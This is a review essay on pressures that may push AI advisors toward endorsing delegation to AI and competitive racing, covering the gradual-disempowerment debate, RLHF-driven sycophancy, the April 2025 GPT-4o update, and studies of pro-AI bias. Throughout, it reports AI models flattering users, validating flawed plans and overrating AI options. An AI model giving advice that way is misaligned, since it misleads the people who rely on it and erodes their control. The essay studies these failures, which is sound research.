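# Pressures on AI advisors to endorse more delegation to AI and harder competition

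## The argument that aligned AI advisors would protect their principals

An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult about what to do, not one that acts for them. Its principal is the person or organisation it serves and whose decision it is. Principals increasingly ask AI advisors about AI itself. Some of their questions concern delegation, which means handing a decision to an AI system so that no human makes or approves it case by case. Others concern racing, which means competing faster or more aggressively because one expects rivals to do the same. A factory owner who installs an AI scheduler because it cuts waste is delegating. If she installs it six months before it is ready because a competitor is about to install one, she is also racing.

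Researchers disagree about whether good advice on these questions would be enough to keep humans in control of their institutions. The disagreement grew out of an argument about how humans might lose that control without anyone taking it from them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to AI, without a takeover at any point. It argues that these institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, and a state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. That reason weakens if AI systems come to do the work better and more cheaply. Firms that cede control to AI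 outcompete those that insist on strict human oversight, and can then use their money to shape policy and public opinion in favour of further handovers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humans irreversibly unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

They also hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants, whether or not it succeeds. This definition is harder to apply when the principal wants something that will reduce the principal's control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, wrote that the scenario does not require AIs to be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions, revolt or collude. Each AI can do as its owner asks, and the owners, under pressure from one another, can keep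 asking for things that leave humans with less say.

### The optimistic reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in the discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, later called Greenblatt's point an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. The argument has the following steps.

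1. People who run states and companies will ask AI systems what a proposed arrangement would lead to, including an arrangement that gives AI more authority.
2. If those systems are capable and aligned with the people asking, they will answer honestly and usefully.
3. The people asking want to keep their power. Shareholders gain nothing from ending up dead or powerless, and the same goes for board members and officials.
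4. So when they learn that an arrangement would disempower them, they will choose a different one.

It follows that at least some humans stay in charge, and they do so out of self-interest, without any grand agreement among rivals.

Greenblatt claimed that people would at least ask for advice before giving away the power to change course. He did not assume that leaders would keep making every decision themselves, and he thought that letting a very capable and truly aligned system decide could be better than taking its advice. He also did not promise that most people would do well, because he worried about small groups using AI to seize power from everyone else. He granted that the argument was not airtight, since everyone might pursue power separately and all end up with little, but he saw no plausible account of how that would happen.

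Greenblatt (2025) made a proposal based on the same idea in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*. Governments would require AI developers to give outside firms deep access for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so that competing providers could align models to different users' interests.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a second version of the argument, about the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, these people can have truthful, superhumanly capable assistants that tell them their present course leads to catastrophe. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI can help them reach agreements, so the essay doubts that they would compete so viciously that all of them lose control. It considers this outcome possible but guesses that it is about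 ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### Doubts about asking, listening and acting

Critics on the forum disputed several steps of the argument. One participant argued that stopping to take advice would be too slow, because once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that gives its human leaders hours or weeks to think will lose to one that does not. Greenblatt answered that leaders only need to ask for advice at some point, not before every decision.

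That is a fair answer for large, deliberate choices, such as whether to put an AI system in charge of a ministry. It is weaker for the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which each handover is small. A manager will ask whether the pricing desk still needs a human to sign off, and is unlikely to ask whether the new arrangement will disempower humanity. She will be warned of that risk only if the advisor raises it when answering the smaller question, or if someone thinks to ask the larger one separately.

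People may also ask for advice and then ignore it. Another participant recalled Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls and would have been told that they would do harm. He either did not ask or did not heed the answer, and it is hard to see why an AI would have had more influence. Even a leader who wants to keep power may accept a bargain that brings wealth and influence for decades and leaves the AI in charge afterwards.

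Even loyal AI advisors may fail to solve coordination problems between their principals. Duvenaud's example is a group of small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat loyal to it alone. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but they might also compete to commit first to threats, or the weaker side might refuse a complicated settlement for fear of losing out under it later. He considers it an open empirical question whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He wrote that if coordination turns out to be difficult, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

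Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, objects that states and corporations will also have AI representatives, with more computing power and better coordination, so individuals could lose ground even if each had a loyal representative. He still expects personal representatives to help at the margin.

### The premise that the advice is sound

All of these objections apply even if the advice is good. Greenblatt made an exception for AIs that deliberately give bad advice, or that don't try to give good advice and hide this. An advisor might do neither and still be biased toward certain answers. It might agree too readily with a principal who already wants to automate, or rate AI options above equally good alternatives. It might overestimate what it can do. Its maker might profit from heavier use, and customers might drop cautious advisors for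 bolder ones. If pressures like these distort the advice, principals can ask for it, listen and act on it, as the optimistic argument assumes, and still delegate more to AI than they would have wished. The argument therefore depends on undistorted advice, and evidence about today's advisors bears on that premise more directly than on the others.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a counter-case to test the optimistic view that aligned advisors would protect their principals. In this scenario, people prefer AI that flatters them and their political faction, and market demand reflects what they like now, which may differ from what serves them later. Developers find that truthful models make their companies look bad on some topics, so they stop offering such models. A company that has done this may not want to admit it internally, so even its owners end up without a truthful advisor.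 States want systems that justify their competitive moves. The scenario ends with no AI warning of an approaching catastrophe.

The author found this more convincing than expected but still did not rate it a large threat. AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest models, and companies could run them internally. The first reason is the weakest for advice on delegation and racing, because such advice is hard to check. A coding error shows up when the program runs, but a company that automated too early may not find out for years, and it cannot see how it would have done had it waited.

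People might also keep relying on an advisor after learning of its faults. Duvenaud expects people to hear about AI systems' biases, and sometimes notice them, but still treat these systems as their most trustworthy source. He compares this to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many politicised topics but still the best source for anyone who does not know an expert.

### What counts as distorted advice

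Advice is distorted when it differs from what the evidence and the principal's considered aims support, whatever the advisor's motive. An advisor that sincerely overrates AI therefore still gives distorted advice.

An AI advisor that recommends delegation is not giving distorted advice if delegation serves its principal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point against Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could manage some things so much better that its principal would gain effective control by letting it decide. Refusing to delegate could then be a grave mistake. An advisor that told everyone to keep a human in charge regardless of the facts would also be giving distorted advice.

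When firms are racing, matching a rival's pace may be best for one firm even though all of them would be better off going slower. An advisor that recommends this to every firm may give each one sound advice and still speed up the race. This is the problem Duvenaud worries about, and removing distortion from the advice would not solve it.

Suppose the head of a freight company asks an AI advisor whether an AI system should set prices and hire drivers without human approval, and whether the company should match a rival that is automating faster. The company quotes three thousand loads a day. A bad quote costs a few hundred dollars and shows up in the accounts within weeks, and customers tend to take the first reasonable offer, so waiting for a human loses business. She should therefore probably delegate pricing. But the evidence could well support keeping human approval for hiring, because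 the company takes on only forty drivers a year, a poor choice may not come to light until after an accident, and a court may ask how the company made that choice.

Neither answer settles how she should respond to the rival. Automatic pricing is profitable whether or not competitors use it, so adopting it is not racing. But the rival has cut its trial period from a year to three months, and she has to decide whether to match that. Matching it makes sense if shippers are about to sign long contracts, because the company couldn't win them afterwards. If shippers change carriers every month, the company can let the rival discover the faults and buy a better system later. An honest advisor could therefore recommend delegating prices and staying out of the race. With different facts, it could recommend that humans approve every price while the company competes aggressively by adding trucks and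 deepening discounts.

### The paired test

Distortion is hard to measure because nobody can look up the right answers to her questions. Duvenaud met a similar difficulty when studying whether AI systems mislead the people who consult them. Decision-makers will usually be wrong about something important even after long consultation, so being misled is a matter of degree. Testers who count only the errors that lead to a wrong decision need to know which decision was right, and they may end up relying on the model's own view.

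A paired test avoids part of the problem. The tester asks the same question twice with one irrelevant detail changed, and checks whether the advice changes. The head of the freight company might say in one version that she loves new technology and in the other that she distrusts it. Or the same pricing service, with the same cost and record, might be described once as an AI system and once as a team of analysts. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can give different answers to an identical question, so testers compare many pairs.

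Suppose an advisor recommends the service in 70 of 100 runs when it is labeled as AI, and in 50 of 100 when it is labeled as a team of analysts. If the label has no bearing on whether the company should buy the service, and the gap is too large to be chance, then the label is distorting some of the advice. The test doesn't show which advice is distorted, because that depends on whether the company should buy the service. The advisor is wrong more often under the analyst label if the company should buy it, and under the AI label if it shouldn't. A gap of zero doesn't show that the advice is sound either, because an advisor that always recommended the service, regardless of the service's record, would also have no gap.

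The tester also has to be right that the detail is irrelevant. The owner's distrust of new technology may come from a failed installation she has not mentioned, in which case a good advisor should give it some weight. The order in which two options appear carries no such information, so if changing the order changes the advice, the result is easy to interpret. A change in response to a principal's evident wishes is harder to interpret, because the advisor could be flattering her or using her wishes as a clue to her aims.

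## Telling principals what they want to hear about handing over decisions

An advisor's answer about delegation may depend on what its principal hopes to hear. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence warrants. A sycophantic advisor encourages an enthusiast to automate and a sceptic to hold back, so sycophancy increases delegation overall only if the principals who ask already lean towards it.

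*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, covering 45 tasks it might take over. Respondents often wanted AI to do much of the work while a person stayed involved or kept the final say, and an advisor could please them by recommending that arrangement. But most managers who ask whether to drop a human sign-off probably hope for a yes, and some will already have sat through a vendor's demonstration.

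### Agreement, validation and flattery

The head of the freight company wants an AI system to hire drivers without human approval. We again assume that the evidence favours keeping human approval. An advisor could please her by agreeing with her about a fact, validating her plan, or flattering her.

Suppose a principal tells her AI advisor that a trial proved an AI system for picking drivers safe, because none of the ten drivers it picked had an accident in three months. Ten drivers over three months can't reveal much about rare accidents. The advisor would point this out to someone who asked without giving an opinion, but it tells her that the trial is convincing. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls this sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim although it would otherwise have answered differently.

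An advisor can validate the principal's plan without saying anything false. Suppose she announces that she will drop the approval step in May and asks for a timetable. The advisor writes one and adds up the hours saved, but doesn't mention that a court may later ask how the company chose a driver. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same failure, in which a sycophantic model accepts a mathematically impossible sales target and plans how to reach it.

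Sometimes the principal never states a plan. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), on how people use language models, describes a professional who asked whether to send a client a status message, then on which day, then at what hour. An advisor can answer each question well and still accept the premise that it should be the one deciding.

Flattery is a matter of tone and need not change the advice. The advisor might tell a principal that she thinks like a true innovator and still recommend keeping the approval step. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that agreement and praise have separable causes inside language models, so a developer could remove the compliments without reducing the agreement. Praise is harder to separate from advice when it is for the plan. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise went to what users had produced or decided, and telling her that the automation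 plan is excellent comes close to recommending it.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Developers train chat models partly on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the chat model's original behaviour.

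Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens when the reward includes a bonus for agreement. If training finds the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/k), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant k sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original, so a smaller k lets the reward change the probabilities more.

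Suppose that

reward = quality + b × agreement,

where agreement is 1 if the answer endorses the principal's plan and 0 if it does not. Take an endorsing answer and a cautious answer of equal quality. The quality terms cancel when one compares them, and training multiplies the odds of endorsing by exp(b/k). With b = 0.5 and k = 0.25, b/k is 2 and exp(2) is about 7.4. A model that endorsed the plan half the time started with odds of 1 to 1. It ends with odds of 7.4 to 1, which means that it endorses the plan 88% of the time.

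The size of the increase depends on the starting point. With the same b and k, a model that endorsed the plan 10% of the time would rise to 45%, but one that endorsed it 1% of the time would reach only 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out more generally that a model confident in its own answer has little room to drift, but a model can rarely be that confident about delegation questions.

A real difference in quality can cancel the bonus. If the cautious answer is better by 0.5, endorsement stays at 50%, and if it is better by 0.75, endorsement falls to 27%. But this works only if the people comparing answers can recognise the better one. They can usually check a sum, but they can't tell from two well-written replies about hiring drivers which one would lead to fewer accidents.

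Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might reward answers that agree with the user. A supportive answer may feel better, even to a grader who does not share the user's belief, or the grader may hold the same mistaken belief. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answer.

They then measured how common the bonus is. They took a set of factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement received the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, so training on approval can also make a model more willing to correct people. However, the questions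 had known answers, which gave the reward models a better chance of scoring the truthful reply higher than they would have on a question such as whether to automate hiring.

The same mathematics gives a correction that subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement at its original level. In the worked example, that amount is b, or 0.5. But the penalty applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so using it for advice on delegation would require a list of the companies that are wrong to delegate, which nobody has.

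### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which approval data probably had this effect. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

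The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example, this means b went up relative to the weight on quality. Thumbs-up data also fits the conjecture about who does the grading, because the person who asked the question rates the reply.

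OpenAI's standard evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

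This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The release decision is more relevant to advice on delegation, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers within days. A manager who has just been told that her automation plan is sound will like that answer too.

OpenAI also noted that a model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory generally does this. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found something similar in financial tasks. Models' performance dropped only a little or moderately when users disputed a correct answer, but much more when the models had information about the user's preferences that contradicted the correct answer. An advisor that has learned over many months that its principal loves automation may therefore give worse advice than one whose principal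 openly disputes its answers.

### Whether sycophantic advice changes what people do

Evidence that sycophancy affects judgment comes mostly from studies of personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

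In one experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Those who received the endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. The effects on judgment were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Those who read an endorsement rated themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

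An October 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported those two experiments, with 1,604 participants. In the third experiment, which the journal version added, some readers were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers trusted the supposed human more, but sycophancy swayed both groups about equally.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found what looks like the opposite result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to split money between a savings account and a fund, or how much to share with a stranger. People read each problem and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without advice, while others first chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

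The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). The chat moved each group about 0.11 standard deviations toward the other, narrowing the gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

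This is probably because three opposing arguments can matter more than five supporting ones if the person had already thought of the five. The chat also made people more accurate on problems with a correct answer, which fits this explanation. The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, and the narrowing shrank to 0.03, too small to distinguish from no effect. With the extra sycophancy, people lost most of the correction the advice would have given them, but their choices were no further apart than if they had asked nobody.

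### How both results can hold

The two teams each compared sycophantic AI with a different alternative. Cheng and colleagues compared it with an AI instructed to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether endorsement made people stubborn or criticism made them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and report that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

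Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral AI in a conflict experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral AI did. They measured different outcomes than Cheng and colleagues did, so this is not a failed replication, but it suggests that criticism accounts for part of the earlier effect.

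A sycophantic advisor can be worse than a franker one and still better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared using a chatbot with using no AI. When they compared their two chatbots with each other, the more sycophantic one left people closer to where they had started, which is the same direction Cheng and colleagues found.

The tasks also differed. People give up a minute-old leaning about a savings account more easily than the belief that they treated a friend fairly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity or self-regard is at stake. They recorded choices, most of which affected participants' pay, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly recorded how right people felt and what they intended to do.

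The freight company's decision shares features with both cases. If its head has no strong view and wants to understand the costs, she resembles the people choosing between a savings account and a fund, and even a sycophantic advisor may raise a point she had missed. If she has spent a year telling her board that the company will be fully automated by spring, she has a position to defend. Greenblatt's argument depends on advice turning leaders like her away from an arrangement they already favour. The shift of 0.11 standard deviations among people with little invested in their leanings is encouraging for that argument, but small.

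### Whether users want more of it

Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because people prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found no demand for more sycophancy. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but none shows a preference for more sycophancy. People also did not seek AI advice mainly on the decisions where it reinforced their leanings. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings than others.

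Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

In a November 2026 study that helps connect these findings, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain gave one model four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, two made it mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the last left its behavior unchanged. They challenged each version repeatedly on factual questions. Then 200 people each discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

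| Version of the model | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions after which users were less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% |

Users rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. They didn't rate the two sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one. Approval seems to rise as a model becomes more agreeable, then level off near the level of today's models. That would explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy, while Ibrahim and colleagues found that people chose a sycophantic AI over a neutral one. If so, a company has little to gain by making its advisor more sycophantic, but something to lose by making it less so.

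Naveed and Fain did not separate the content of the model's answers from their style, so users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's style more than its disagreement. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

### A test with principals who want to delegate

One experiment, reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), did separate substance from tone, on a topic close to delegation. In it, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either shifted toward their view or kept to a balanced one, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Shifting toward the person's view raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments. People seem to notice and discount agreement that comes with praise. The head of the freight company might then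 see through an advisor that calls her a visionary, but trust one that calmly tells her the figures support her.

Sun and Wang's participants, though, gave opinions about a technology and had no task of their own to hand over. Literature searches found no experiment on whether an advisor's recommendation changes when the principal says she wants to delegate.

The nearest result comes from a benchmark that Naveed and Fain ran on their four versions, in which a user asked for feedback on an argument, a poem or a piece of mathematics. When the user added that they really liked the work, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that were not ties. When the user said they disliked it, the feedback became more positive in 2.2%. A similar swing is plausible when someone asks for feedback on a plan to automate hiring that they wrote and like.

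A paired test could show whether an advisor tells principals what they want to hear about handing over decisions. Testers would keep the facts about a freight company the same and change one sentence, so that the principal hopes to hand the decision over, hopes to keep a person in charge, or expresses no hope. The prompt should state her aims, such as the lowest cost with no rise in accidents, so that the advisor need not infer them from her hopes. If she expresses a hope, the prompt should also say that it is a hunch she had before she saw the figures. The testers would ask about pricing, where the evidence favours delegation, and about hiring, where it does not. They would score the recommendation, the arguments left out and the praise separately.

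*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) used matched pairs to test when AI agents should ask permission before acting. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. A test of advisors would therefore need many phrasings of each version.

Suppose the advisor recommended automatic hiring in 40% of runs when the principal didn't say what she hoped for, 65% when she said she hoped to delegate, and 35% when she said she hoped to keep a person making the decision. The 25-point rise would be a distortion in favour of delegation. The fall of only 5 points would suggest a cause besides sycophancy, because sycophancy alone should shift the advice about equally in both directions.

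That would show what advisors recommend, but not what principals then do. To find that out, researchers could ask managers which way they lean on a real decision with money at stake, such as letting an AI system screen applicants without review. They would then randomly assign each manager an ordinary advisor, a neutral one, a more sycophantic one or none. Comparing the ordinary advisor with no advisor would show whether managers who lean toward delegation do better with an AI advisor than without one. Comparing the ordinary advisor with the neutral one would show how much worse they do because of its sycophancy.

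## Favouring AI over human alternatives

An AI advisor may have a pro-AI bias, meaning that it rates AI-related options above equally good or better alternatives, even when its principal hasn't indicated what she wants to hear. Unlike sycophancy, this bias pushes both enthusiasts and sceptics toward AI, so it could increase delegation by both.

An advisor is biased towards AI if it overrates AI options, for example by overestimating what AI jobs pay while getting similar jobs outside AI about right. It is also biased if it picks an algorithm over a person who has done the same job better. Frequent recommendations of AI are not enough to show this bias, because they may be correct. If someone asks which industries are growing, for example, the advisor may be right to put AI first.

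### How often models recommend AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and startups. They wrote 20 questions, such as what the top five career paths are right now, and phrased each one five ways. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI. The models had to list five recommendations, starting with the strongest.

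AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did, with an average position of 1.23. Nearly every list of startup ideas or things to study included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence and do not count it as bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list. They asked for software ideas in some of the startup questions, and leaving AI out of those answers would be odd. In every prompt they asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and this wording probably mattered too. *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, a 2026 paper under review that they cite, found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. A manager who asks for the most promising way to cut costs right now may therefore hear about AI more often than one who asks how to cut costs.

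### Overrated salaries and graduate numbers

Trabelsi and colleagues tested whether models overrate AI by comparing the models' predictions with official records. They began with applications that US employers filed to hire foreign workers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled jobs. A language model sorted the jobs into AI and non-AI by title, and a human expert who checked 200 of the titles agreed with the model on 95% of them.

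They then matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 non-AI jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and official wage level. Without matching, a model that overestimated all software salaries in California would look biased toward AI because many AI jobs are there.

The models estimated each job's salary from its title, occupation, location, industry and year. On average they overestimated salaries by 3.5% for non-AI jobs and 11.0% for AI jobs, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models showed a gap in the same direction, ranging from 4.6 to 18.9 points.

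Matched jobs can still differ in other ways, such as their city. Trabelsi and colleagues therefore took 495 matched pairs and showed the models each job twice, once with its own title and once with its partner's. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2% on average. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the title must have caused the increase. This is the paper's strongest evidence that an AI label alone changes a model's estimate.

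However, a job title is relevant to estimating pay, because work with an AI title may pay more. In the official records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid 2.7% more than their partners. Raising the estimates by 2.7% would have been reasonable, but the models' estimates were about 7.3% higher than that (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.073).

The size of this excess depends on the official figures, which are prevailing wages, the going rate for an occupation in an area. Employers have to match or exceed that rate, so the figures don't show what they paid. If companies pay AI specialists further above the going rate than they pay other staff, the true premium is larger than 2.7%, and some of the apparent bias is accurate knowledge of the job market.

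The other set of records avoids this problem because it contains actual counts. The models predicted how many degrees and certificates a US college programme awarded in a given year. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 304 annual records of AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. The matched programmes offered the same level of award in the same year and region, at institutions of similar type and size, and had awarded similar numbers the year before. The researchers also gave the models the previous year's number.

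The models overestimated the AI programmes about 28% more than the others. If a cybersecurity programme and an AI programme each awarded 19 degrees, a model with this bias that predicted the cybersecurity figure correctly would predict about 25 for the AI programme.

General enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain this, because the comparison programmes also taught computing. But many AI programmes are new, and new programmes have few graduates. When Trabelsi and colleagues kept only the programmes with a record from the year before, the excess fell to 15% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 31%). So the models probably overrate AI programmes, but much of the 28% may come from expecting too many graduates from new ones. The excess also varied widely between models. It was 92% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the latter was too small to distinguish from no effect.

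Managers are more likely to ask how much time AI would save. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had models judge whether AI could at least halve the time needed for each of 18,796 job tasks. The models answered once from memory and once with news articles, research abstracts and facts about the occupation. Their estimates from memory were higher, and in many industries they were far above the share of work people were using Claude for.

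Usage is a poor measure of what AI can do, because people may not have tried it on tasks where it would help. The drop in the estimates when the models had evidence to read is more informative. Where the answers with and without evidence differed, human and AI judges preferred the one based on evidence in over 72% of cases. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that models without evidence tend to be too optimistic about time savings.

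The answer can also depend heavily on which model the manager asks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) cites a test by Yin and colleagues in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 labelled the same tasks by how far AI could speed them up. The models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels, and their average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also compared three newer models on its own index, and their averages were much closer, between 29.0 and 33.1.

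### Choosing between a person and an algorithm

People often distrust algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoid betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and the opposite tendency algorithm appreciation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the aversion.

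Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, used two methods to test whether language models favour algorithms over human experts. First, they asked models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The tasks included driving a truck and hiring and firing employees, and most came from a survey of people by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019). The models had no information about how well either the expert or the algorithm had performed.

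In the second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. For example, a cardiologist and an algorithm had each predicted which patients had heart disease. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. The expert had the better record in half of the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so an unbiased model would have bet on each equally often.

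The language models that Bo and colleagues tested in 2024 said they trusted human experts more than algorithms, but most of them tended to bet on the algorithms. The study's statistical model implies that, on a typical task, the smaller language models chose the better predictor 78% of the time when it was an algorithm and only 31% of the time when it was a person. When both predictors were algorithms, the language models had no consistent preference, so the human label probably caused the difference.

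These results are out of date. In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The average trust ratings for experts and algorithms were nearly equal, and only GPT-5 had a significant gap, in favour of algorithms. Yet all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. This can happen if a model rates the algorithm slightly higher on many tasks and the expert much higher on a few.

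The betting bias shrank. For the smaller of the new models, the same calculation gives 98% when the better predictor was an algorithm and 93% when it was a person. The remaining difference is borderline significant (p = 0.06), so it could be due to chance.

Newer models therefore mostly follow a track record when they have one. But a manager considering a new AI system often has no record except the vendor's, so her question resembles the trust-rating task more than the betting task. The newer models' shift toward algorithms is in those ratings, and it isn't necessarily a bias, since algorithms may deserve more trust than they did in 2024.

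Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, came closer to a real question about delegation. They asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring identifies top candidates better than human-only hiring, and whether they agreed with the reverse claim. All ten favoured AI-assisted hiring, with average scores from 0.29 to 1.04 on a scale from −2 to 2.

Many of the models rejected the claim for human-only hiring more firmly than they endorsed the claim for AI. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost neutral on the claim for AI, at 0.07, but scored 1.00 for rejecting the claim for human-only hiring. An advisor like this might not urge a manager to buy an AI system, but it could still dispute her reasons for not buying one.

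Guey and colleagues sensibly advise organisations not to rely on a model's own opinion when deciding whether to use AI in hiring. But their result doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the study had no correct answer to compare their responses with. The models also had to choose from fixed answers, and might have added conditions if they had been allowed to. A company that uses AI-assisted hiring can still have a person make every decision.

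Models sometimes favour humans over AI. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. When told that nine human experts had all given the same wrong answer, the models gave it too in 37 to 64% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the nine were other language models, the figure was 16 to 39%. Models also prefer writing labelled as human, according to *The human-authorship halo* (2025).

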